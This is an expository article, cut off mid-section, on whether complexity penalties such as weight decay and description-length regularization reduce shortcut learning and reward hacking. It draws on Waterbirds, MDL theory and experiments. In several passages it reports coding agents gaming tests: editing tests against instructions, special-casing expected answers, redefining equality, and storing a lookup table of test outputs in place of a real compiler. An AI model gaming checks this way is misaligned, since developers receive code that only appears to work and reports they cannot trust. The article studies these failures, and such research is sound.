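# Penalizing internal complexity to reduce reward hacking and shortcut learning

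## What are shortcuts and reward hacking, and why might simplicity help?

A complexity penalty is a term in a neural network's training objective that grows with some measure of the network's complexity. Statisticians have long used such penalties to keep models from fitting noise. Some researchers hope they will also help with shortcut learning and reward hacking, two failures in which a model scores well in training by a route its designers did not intend. If the intended solution is also the simplest one available, a complexity penalty pushes the model toward it.

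A neural network computes its output through layers of connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. Training changes the weights in small steps, in whatever direction improves a score. For a classifier, the score is a loss, which falls as the predictions get closer to the correct labels. For a language model in reinforcement learning, it is a reward for each attempt at a task. If the designers want something but don't include it in the score or the data, it has no influence on the result.

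### Birds and backgrounds

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails when an incidental correlation in that data no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples. One network recognized cows well but failed when they were not on grass. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays partly by identifying which hospital had taken the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

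Much of the research on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds of water or land, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the core feature, meaning the property the designers want the decision to rest on. The background is incidental, but in the training images it nearly always matches the type of bird. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, against 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). A rule that uses only the background therefore gets 95% of the training images right.

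In the test images, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so the background gives no information about the bird (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was 60.0%, while random guessing would get 50%. This second figure is the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually one in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It is the main measure in this field because the average hides the failure almost completely.

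The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it still did badly on new images from its worst group. One explanation, from the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), is that a large network may memorize the images that contradict the shortcut instead of learning the relevant feature from them.

*AIM* (2025) describes a harder version of the dataset, Waterbirds 100%, in which every training image matches bird to background. Both cues always predict the same label, so the images provide no evidence of which one the labels refer to.

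### A coding agent and its tests

Reward hacking, which some authors call specification gaming, is getting a high score from the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares the true reward, which is the quality the designers intend, with the proxy reward, which is the score used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving) where the first scores higher on the proxy reward and the second scores higher on the true reward.

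Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. Each clean room is worth one point of true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but it rarely is. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards can be unhackable, meaning free of such reversals, only if one of them is constant. The theorem shows only that a reversal exists, not that training will find it.

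The informal version of this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

The clearest current cases of reward hacking come from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs. Developers often reward these agents for passing unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected output. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing tests as a proxy for working code. An agent can pass the tests by fixing the bug, but if it can edit the tests, it can also rewrite them so that the broken code passes.

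*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat on coding tests. It altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and instructed the models to follow the specification. No solution that does so can pass the altered tests, so a model that passes has cheated. GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76% of the tasks in one version built from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, against explicit instructions. OpenAI's models often left the tests alone and wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

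A footnote in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that these models were not, strictly speaking, hacking a reward, because models receive no reward during an evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, treats cheating in an evaluation as evidence of what the model learned to do in training, where it was rewarded for its score.

### Why training does not choose the intended solution

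The bird classifier and the coding agent share a problem called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The pipeline selects only for that performance, so which of these predictors it returns is arbitrary from the designers' point of view. D'Amour and colleagues varied details such as the random seed in pipelines for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which each probe a particular aspect of behavior.

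Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of underspecification. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could therefore separate the two classes by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, which was consistent with all the training images.

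For the coding agent the tie is between rewards. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, who count both shortcuts and reward hacking as forms of underspecification, note that a policy that solves the task and one that reads the unit tests may earn the same reward. Training then reinforces the hack just as it would reinforce a real solution, as Gui (2026) observes in *Coding or Cheating?*

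Shortcut learning can also lead to reward hacking. Many language models are trained against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *DynaCF* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn shortcuts, such as scoring answers by their length or formatting. A language model trained against it may then amplify the flaw into reward hacking.

The problem is worse when the unintended solution scores strictly better than the intended one, rather than tying with it. D'Amour and colleagues classify these cases separately, as structural failures. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have carried information absent from the rest of the image, in which case the most accurate classifier on those data had to use them. Reward hacking is often similar, because an agent that can't solve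 a task honestly can still pass the test by tampering with it.

### What a complexity penalty adds

If the objective leaves the choice open, one remedy is to add a term that closes it:

total objective = loss + λ × complexity

The number λ (lambda), which is zero or greater, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss. In reinforcement learning, the negative expected reward replaces the loss. The most common penalty is on the sum of the squared weights, for which Sagawa and colleagues give 0.0001 as the usual λ in ResNet-50.

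A little algebra shows what such a term can do. Suppose that training could end at either of two solutions, the intended one and a hack. The total objective is lower for the intended solution exactly when

λ × (complexity of the hack − complexity of the intended solution) > loss of the intended solution − loss of the hack.

If the losses are equal, the right-hand side is zero and any positive λ works, provided the hack is more complex. If the hack has a lower loss, λ must be large enough to make up the difference, and a λ of that size also penalizes everything else the network has learned. If the hack is simpler and its loss is no higher, no positive λ helps. The inequality also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it compares finished solutions, and training by small steps may never reach the better one.

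Everything then depends on how one measures complexity. The main candidates count quite different things.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Weight norm | The overall size of the weights, usually the sum of their squares |
| Sparsity | How few weights are nonzero, how few units are active, or how few input features are in use |
| Interaction order | How many input variables one must consider together to account for a part of the output |
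| Description length | The bits needed to state the model, or to state the data given the model |
| Flatness | How little the training objective changes when the weights shift slightly (the penalty falls on the opposite, sharpness) |
| Information through a bottleneck | How much about the input passes through a deliberately restricted layer |

A network can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. For example, a model with very few nonzero weights may still combine many inputs at once. Each measure is also a proxy for the kind of simplicity the designers want, so Goodhart's law applies once training starts to minimize it.

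### Simple behavior and simple internals

"Simple" can describe what a network does or how it does it, and arguments for complexity penalties tend to shift between these two meanings.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied the simplicity of the functions that neural networks compute. Their networks had seven binary inputs and one binary output, so a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, records a network's entire behavior. A string that compresses well means a simple function. They drew the weights at random 100 million times and found that, before any training, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. This is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit data with simple functions even without a penalty on complexity. When the function to be learned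 was simple, networks with a weaker bias that were trained on half of the 128 inputs made clearly more mistakes on the other half.

Their measure uses only the outputs, whereas the weight norm depends on the internals and can change while the behavior stays fixed. In a network of the usual rectified linear units, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, doubling every weight into a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the outputs exactly the same but generally changes the sum of squares. Two networks can also give identical answers on the training images of Waterbirds 100% while computing quite different things, if one uses the birds and the other uses the backgrounds.

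Most of the penalties in the table act on a network's internals, whereas shortcuts and hacks are behaviors. Whether and how a penalty on internals changes behavior depends on the network and the task, so experiments are necessary. Researchers often examine internals with a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal activations (the values its units take on a given input). The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results with a constant, and treats a high total as a sign that the concept is present. A probe that finds "water background" inside a bird classifier shows that the information is present but not that the classifier's decision depends on it, since, as Fel and colleagues stress, a network can encode a concept without relying on it.

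### The hope and the worry

A complexity penalty might discourage hacks if they are special cases added to a general solution. An agent that can both write working code and recognize its grader would be simpler without the second ability. Similarly, the background rule in Waterbirds gets 240 training images wrong, so a network that uses it must also memorize those exceptions to get a perfect training score, while a rule about birds covers them without memorization. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report an extreme case from a task that asked coding agents to write a C compiler. One agent instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such a table needs a new entry for every new test and a real compiler does not, so with enough tests the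 compiler should become the shorter program. On this view, a penalty would outweigh the benefit of storing the exceptions.

The worry is that the shortcut is the simpler solution. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler. It took 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The table was shorter and passed more of the visible tests. Line counts measure the program the agent wrote, not the network inside the agent, but a shortcut can be the simpler solution for a network too. The star-and-moon classifier relied on position even though shape was available. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) attributes the overuse of backgrounds on Waterbirds to simplicity bias, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports that a language model took longer to exploit a leaked answer when the leak required some arithmetic. Rewriting an assertion in a test file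 is usually less work than finding the bug. If ordinary training already favors simple functions, and this is why classifiers rely on the background, then a penalty that strengthens this preference could entrench the shortcut.

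## When does the shortest description of the data rely on a shortcut?

The same complexity penalty can remove a shortcut or entrench it, depending on the amount of training data. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, makes it possible to calculate which will happen, because it measures a model's complexity and its errors in the same unit, the bit. It treats learning as compression, so the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the training labels, including the description of the model itself.

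### Bits for the model and bits for the labels

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender could transmit the labels one at a time, at about one bit each if there are two equally common classes. Alternatively, she could transmit a model that predicts the labels from the images, and then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the exact labels. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

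description length = bits for the model + bits for the labels given the model

An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a label to which the model gave probability p. A label takes 0.014 bits if the model gave it a probability of 99%, one bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. The sum of these bits over the training set is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers already minimize. The bits for the model are then a complexity penalty, with λ equal to 1 if both terms are in bits.

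The number of bits needed to describe the model depends on a code the two parties agree on beforehand. Under any such code, at most 2^k models can have a description of k bits or fewer, so in choosing the code the parties decide which models get short descriptions.

In the Waterbirds training set, the background rule gives the wrong label for 240 of the 4,795 images. If it makes every prediction with 95% confidence, encoding the labels takes 0.07 bits for each image it gets right and 4.3 bits for each it gets wrong, or about 1,370 bits in all. A rule about birds that got every label right would eliminate nearly all of these bits, but it gives the shorter total description only if it takes less than 1,370 more bits to state than the background rule. That is the size of a text file of about 170 characters, which isn't much space for the extra code needed to recognize birds instead of water.

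With 100 times as many images in the same proportions, the exceptions would take 100 times as many bits to describe, but the bird rule would take no more.

### How the best model changes with the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this observation into a general theory of which features a network will use. Write L(p) for the bits needed to state a model p, and N for the number of training examples. The description length of one particular dataset is

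L(p) + sum over the examples of −log₂ p(label | input)

The next step is to average over all the datasets of size N that the same source could have produced. The sum becomes N times the expected cost of one label, which has two parts. One is the entropy H, the bits that even a perfect predictor would need because the labels are partly random. The other is the divergence D(p), the extra bits per label that the model costs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs.) So

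expected description length = L(p) + N × H + N × D(p)

The middle term is the same for every model and can't affect the choice. What remains is the model cost plus N times the excess label cost:

best model = the p with the smallest L(p) + N × D(p)

As a function of N, this is a straight line for each model. The line starts at L(p) and rises by D(p) with every example. A crude but simple model starts low and climbs steeply, and an accurate but complex model starts high and climbs slowly. Where two lines cross, the better model changes. For a simpler model 1 and a more accurate model 2, that happens at

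N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

Marty and colleagues apply this to three kinds of model. A shortcut model uses a simple cue that is only fairly reliable. A robust model uses the core feature. An environment-specific model identifies the source of each example and uses the correlations specific to that source. For example, a pneumonia classifier might identify the hospital and then adjust for how common the disease is among that hospital's patients. Such a model can be more accurate than the robust one on the training distribution, but it may fail at a new hospital.

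Some invented numbers show how the choice shifts:

| Model | Model cost (bits) | Excess bits per example | Total at N = 1,000 | Total at N = 10,000 | Total at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.20 | **300** | 2,100 | 20,100 |
| Robust | 1,100 | 0.05 | 1,150 | **1,600** | 6,100 |
| Environment-specific | 5,100 | 0 | 5,100 | 5,100 | **5,100** |

The robust model gives a shorter description than the shortcut above 1,000 / 0.15, or about 6,700 examples. The environment-specific model gives a shorter description than the robust model above 4,000 / 0.05, or 80,000 examples. Between those limits, the robust model, which the designers want, gives the shortest description.

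Suppose that the designers double the weight on the model term, L(p), so that the objective is 2 × L(p) + N × D(p). Both limits double, to about 13,300 and 160,000. At 10,000 examples, the shortcut now totals 2,200 and the robust model 2,700, so the heavier penalty has replaced the robust model with the shortcut. At 100,000 examples, the robust model totals 7,200 and the environment-specific model 10,200, so the heavier penalty has replaced the environment-specific model with the robust one.

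Only the ratio of λ to N matters for the choice, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as discarding half of the data. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can itself act as a complexity penalty. Designers who don't know whether they are above or below the window can't tell whether to raise or lower the penalty.

There may also be no window in which the robust model gives the shortest description. If the robust model in the table took more than 3,850 bits to describe, the shortest description would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment-specific model at 25,000 examples, and no value of λ would select the robust one. In a dataset like Waterbirds 100%, where both cues always agree, the divisor in the crossing formula is zero, so more data of the same kind never makes up for the extra bits needed to describe the more complex rule. The dataset's designers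 would have to add examples in which the cues disagree.

Something similar probably holds for reward hacks, although a reward doesn't measure how many bits it takes to encode the labels. Some models in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues redefined equality, a short trick that works for any number of tests. Storing the expected answer to each test needs a longer description as the number of tests grows. A heavier penalty should discourage storing answers, and might well encourage redefining equality.

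### Measuring model cost by how fast a network learns

It isn't obvious how to calculate L(p) for a real network. Writing out a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, which would far exceed any saving on the labels. But most of those bits have little effect on what the network does.

Prequential coding is a way to send the model without writing out its weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a protocol between two people, Alice and Bob. They start with identical copies of an untrained or pretrained network and agree on every detail of the training procedure. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels.

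1. Alice encodes the first label using the network's current prediction, and sends it.
2. Bob decodes it with his copy of the network.
3. Both train their copies on that example in exactly the same way.
4. They repeat this with the next example until the labels run out.

At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained network as Alice. The number of bits Alice has sent is the sum of the network's losses on the examples, each measured just before the network trained on that example.

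That total covers both the labels and the model, so the next job is to separate them. Marty and colleagues count the loss that the final network would still incur as the cost of the labels, and the rest as the cost of the model:

model cost ≈ sum over the examples of (loss at that point in training − final loss)

The model's description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of loss against examples seen. Suppose each label takes 1 bit to encode for the first 100 examples, 0.4 bits for the next 900, and 0.1 bits after that. The model's description length is then 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.3 = 360 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

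The exact calculation would require training a new network for every additional example. Marty and colleagues instead retrained at exponentially increasing dataset sizes and used each network to encode the next block of labels. To measure the description length for a single feature, they shuffled all the others so that only that feature could predict the label.

The result depends on both the training procedure and the rule. Donoway and colleagues stress that two algorithms can give different values for the same data and starting network because, for example, a faster learning rate changes the whole curve.

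### Digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. The core feature was the digit's shape. They also colored each digit red or green. In one environment red went with the high digits and green with the low ones, and in the other the colors were reversed. They could also add a watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the right edge, drawn from a set of patterns specific to that environment. The watermark alone reveals nothing about the label, but a network that has memorized the patterns can use the watermark to tell which color goes with the high digits.

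They compared a shortcut with the robust model by putting three quarters of the images in one environment and leaving out the watermarks. Color predicted 75% of the labels, and shape predicted all of them. They then compared the robust model with an environment-specific one by dividing the images equally between the environments, which made color useless on its own, and flipping 15% of the labels before coloring the digits. Shape predicted 85% of these labels. A network that memorized all 100 watermarks, 50 per environment, could combine them with color to predict every label.

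They then trained small networks on datasets of increasing size. They measured how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature among the test images and recording how far the accuracy fell. In the first setting, the networks relied on color when data were scarce and later switched to shape. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then declined as the networks learned the watermarks, so additional data made the classifier less robust.

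The switching points also moved as the theory predicts. The switch away from color came with less data when the color cue was noisier, and the switch to watermarks took more data when the set of watermarks was larger. Across all settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

The prediction and the observation agree closely, but they aren't fully independent, because the model description lengths come from learning curves of the same kind of network trained on one feature at a time. The experiment most directly shows that how fast a network learns each feature alone predicts which feature it will rely on when they are available together. This is useful to know even if nothing in the network amounts to counting bits.

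The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses its own separate set of features, but real networks shifted gradually and mixed features around the switching point. In natural images, the features may not separate at all. The experiment's images were semi-synthetic and only 32 pixels wide, partly because every point on a prequential curve requires training a network from scratch. Marty and colleagues varied the data, not the weight of a complexity penalty, so they didn't test the formula's implication that a heavier penalty hurts at 10,000 examples and helps at 100,000.

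### Description length as a training penalty

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) puts description length into the training objective. The networks are small and recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward. Their task is to predict the next symbol in strings from six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One language contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Another adds an equal number of c's. Two consist of correctly matched brackets, one with a single kind of bracket and the other with two kinds. The last two are nested additions such as ((1+1)+1) and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep."

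For each of these languages, Abudy and colleagues had a "golden" network that implemented a correct solution. They built some of these networks by hand and took others from earlier searches. They then started training from the golden network. Training on a good objective should keep that network or find one that is equally good, so any decline points to a fault in the objective rather than a failure to find the solution.

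A network's description length was the total length of the codes for its units, connections and weights. Each weight was written as a fraction, with one code for the numerator and another for the denominator. The weight 0.02234 has a longer code than 1/10, even though it is smaller, because as a fraction it is 1117/50,000.

The two standard penalties would rank those weights the other way. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares (in a linear model, L2 gives ridge regression). Both measure size, which is a poor guide to how much information a weight holds. Abudy and colleagues note that a network could in principle store an entire training set in a single weight. For example, one could write the Waterbirds labels as 4,795 binary digits after a point. The result is a number between 0 and 1, so it adds little to an L1 or L2 penalty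 and only one to a count of nonzero weights, but a description-length penalty counts every digit. In practice a 32-bit weight can't hold that much, but about 150 of them could, and large networks have millions.

In the main experiment, a genetic algorithm made random changes to the networks and kept those that scored better. The table gives the selected networks' loss on test strings, relative to the best possible loss. Zero is perfect, and one figure is negative because the test set is finite.

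| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested addition | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

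With L1 and L2 penalties, the networks moved away from the perfect solution, in most cases because they overfitted the training strings. On the language with two kinds of bracket, both penalties did worse than no penalty, although the runs without a penalty had a cap on network size. Penalizing description length kept the golden networks for the simplest languages and compressed the larger, hand-built ones. The network for nested addition shrank from 967 bits to 431 and predicted as well as before.

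The two gaps of 2.0% show the trade-off from the worked example. With two kinds of bracket, the search found a network that was 252 bits shorter than the golden one and needed only 9 more bits to encode the training data. By the two-part standard this is a clear improvement, yet the network is slightly wrong. In the English fragment, the shortest description of the training data was not quite the true grammar. The selected network was less than half as long as the golden one and fitted the training sentences marginally better, but it gave zero probability to a word that occurs in the test sentences.

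Two more experiments tested whether the result depended on the search method. When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, the gap for description length was at most 0.8%. L1 and L2 now did little damage in the languages that require only counting, but in the English fragment their gaps were 12.7% and 39.3%. Abudy and colleagues also tried gradient descent, the small-step method that developers normally use, on the three languages whose golden networks could be trained this way. L1 and L2 again made the golden networks worse, by up to 5%, while training without a penalty barely changed them. Abudy and colleagues set λ to 1 in these runs, and a weaker penalty would probably have done less harm.

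The gradient-descent experiment did not include description length because a tiny change in a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one, so the penalty has no useful slope. Testing description length required genetic search instead. The gradient-descent runs finished on a personal computer in under an hour. Each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to train networks whose complete descriptions fit in a few hundred bits, so nobody could use this method to train a language model.

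A smooth approximation would avoid this problem. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed one for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. Under their penalty, a weight adds few bits to the description length if it lies near one of a few shared values or if its exact value doesn't matter. They tested the penalty on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and measured accuracy on strings longer than those in training.

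Shaw and colleagues built a solution by hand that had a model cost of about 870 bits and was 100% accurate on the longer strings. When they trained the network from random weights with the same penalty, it fitted the training strings perfectly, but its model cost was 2.8 million bits and its accuracy on longer strings was 60.4%, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training. The objective therefore ranks the general solution far ahead of the trained one, but gradient descent did not find it. In a simpler network, they traced a similar failure to the shared values, which had merged into a single cluster.

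### Why compression does not guarantee robustness

There is a classic argument that short descriptions generalize. If a rule has a description of k bits and gets all n training examples right, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

There are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit all the data by luck. With 95% confidence, a rule of 1,100 bits that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most about 8%. For a rule of 100 bits, the bound is under 1%. The bound is calculated the same way for intended rules and shortcuts, so a shortcut that fits the data and is shorter than the intended rule gets the better guarantee.

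Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The intended rule accepts strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s. If the training strings have at most four characters, the rule accepts only 01 and 0011 among them. A list of those two strings can be shorter than a program that counts, but it wrongly rejects every longer string that fits the rule.

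*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) brings the classic argument closer to real networks. It studies the prequential regret, which is the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on its own training labels. Unlike the measure of Donoway and colleagues, which subtracts the loss on held-out data, the regret counts memorized labels as part of the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights for networks that fit their training data nearly perfectly and meet a further technical condition, and they used this to derive a bound on test error. They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the regret and the gap between training and test error.

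This is good evidence that compression is associated with ordinary generalization. It has no bearing on shortcuts, because the theorem assumes that all the examples come from one distribution and are split at random into a training set and a test set. If the background matches the bird in 95% of all the images, it matches in about 95% of each set. A classifier that relies on the background then does about as well on the test images as on the training images, and the bound holds. Its accuracy drops only when the match between birds and backgrounds changes, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

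### Simple in which language?

The number of bits needed to describe a model depends on the description language. The rule that classifies Waterbirds images by the bird takes only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for "bird," as does the shortcut of classifying them by the background in a language that has a command for "water" instead. Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle is a version of this problem in philosophy.

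The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By a standard theorem, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Shaw and colleagues build on this theorem, but they caution that the constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. In the worked example, the models' lengths differ by 1,000 and 4,000 bits. A translator could easily be longer than that, so changing the language could move both limits of the robust window or eliminate the window.

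An experiment by Yang, Li and colleagues shows how much the language can matter. They trained Transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One model had all of its earlier working in context. The other, a recursive model, solved each subproblem in a fresh context containing only that subproblem. They proved that the two have nearly the same guarantee for new examples from the training distribution. They then planted misleading cues in the training data, such as an intermediate value that always equaled the final answer, and afterwards broke the link. Across six such cues, the full-context model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and 70% to 99% of its answers were the ones the cue suggested. The recursive model's accuracy stayed between 86% and 99.7%.

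In terms of description length, the recursive model uses a language that cannot express rules reading outside the current subproblem. The designers removed the shortcut by changing the language. Increasing λ would not have removed it, because the shortcut was the shorter rule. But the designers had to know in advance which information was irrelevant. The equivalent for a bird classifier would be to crop the background out of its images.

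A network's architecture and initial weights also act as a language. Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias just by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. Training usually produced functions simpler than the target with the narrow range and more complex than the target with the wide one. This worked in networks of tanh units, but the range made hardly any difference in networks of rectified linear units.

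For current models, pretraining probably matters more than any of this. If Alice and Bob start from a pretrained network, their message only has to encode what the network hasn't learned yet. Marty and colleagues suggest that this makes complex robust solutions available with less data. If pretraining shortened the description of the robust model in the worked example from 1,100 bits to 300, its window would widen to between about 1,300 and 96,000 examples. The 170 characters available for recognizing birds also seem less restrictive if the network has already learned what a bird is.

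Pretraining can also shorten the description of the wrong solution. If it cut the environment-specific model's description from 5,100 bits to 1,500 and left the others unchanged, the robust window would close at 8,000 examples. A language model trained on a lot of test code presumably already contains much of the description of a test-gaming policy. It is also hard to guess which cue will be simpler for a pretrained model. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a language model that learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. Tests on English code and Spanish prose showed that it had learned to distinguish the two languages rather than code from prose.

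In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) measured such preferences in GPT-2, an early language model, before fine-tuning it. They rewarded the model for continuing a film review in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and in a negative tone otherwise. During training, a second, irrelevant feature, such as the word "review" before the rating, always appeared together with the target. For each feature, they had measured beforehand how many bits it took to describe whether it was present, with the help of the pretrained model. The fewer bits the target took relative to the irrelevant feature, the more reward the trained model earned on prompts that had only one of the two.

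Counterexamples, which show the irrelevant feature without the target, could overcome the preference, but the number required depended on how hard the target was to detect compared with the irrelevant feature. When the target was very easy to detect, the model ignored the irrelevant feature without any counterexamples. For the rating, about 5% of the training prompts had to be counterexamples, and for one target that was much harder to detect, about half had to be.

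## Do weight decay, smaller networks and early exits reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Penalizing description length directly takes too much computation for large networks, so developers encourage simplicity in ways that take less. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and in its basic form amounts to an L2 penalty. Developers can also choose a smaller network, or let the network produce an output before its last layer. To judge whether these methods reduce reliance on shortcuts, it helps to know how much of that reliance comes from networks' existing tendency toward simplicity.

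### When the easier cue is always right

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets and measured the complexity of each cue by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. If all the positive examples lie to the right of zero on a line and all the negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five stretches along the line, the boundary needs four pieces.

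One of their datasets had one simple coordinate and 49 five-stretch coordinates, any of which was enough to classify every example. The trained networks used only the simple one. Randomizing it reduced their performance to chance, while randomizing the other 49 together changed nothing. In another dataset, the simple coordinate was ambiguous for some examples, so a straight boundary on it could reach only 95% accuracy, while the harder coordinates still allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and misclassified some examples as a result.

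Shah and colleagues also made an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image has a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Four types of network relied only on the digit, although the photographs alone are enough for 95.4% accuracy. Averaging several networks didn't help, and neither did adversarial training, which uses slightly altered inputs chosen to cause mistakes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with ten digits and ten kinds of photograph. When digits and photographs were paired at random, the network's answer matched the digit about 99% of the time.

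Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such evidence comes from semi-synthetic datasets, where the features are relatively easy to identify. These datasets are also extreme because, as in Waterbirds 100%, the two cues never disagree in training. But they do show that ordinary training can settle on the simplest sufficient cue and ignore the rest, and a penalty that favors the same cue would not correct this.

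### How an L2 penalty moves weight to the background

An explicit penalty can create reliance on a shortcut even where there was none before. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved this for ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty. In their setting, each input has a core part and a background part. The label depends only on the core part, plus random noise, but the background is correlated with the core. The model multiplies each input variable by a weight, adds up the results, and minimizes

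average squared error + λ × sum of squared weights

Bombari and Mondelli measure how much a model relies on an image's background by keeping the background and replacing the core part of the image with an unrelated one. For example, they might replace a boat on blue water with a truck. If the output still leans toward "boat," only the background can be responsible. Their measure is the covariance between the model's output on these composites and the labels of the original images, which is zero for a model that ignores the background.

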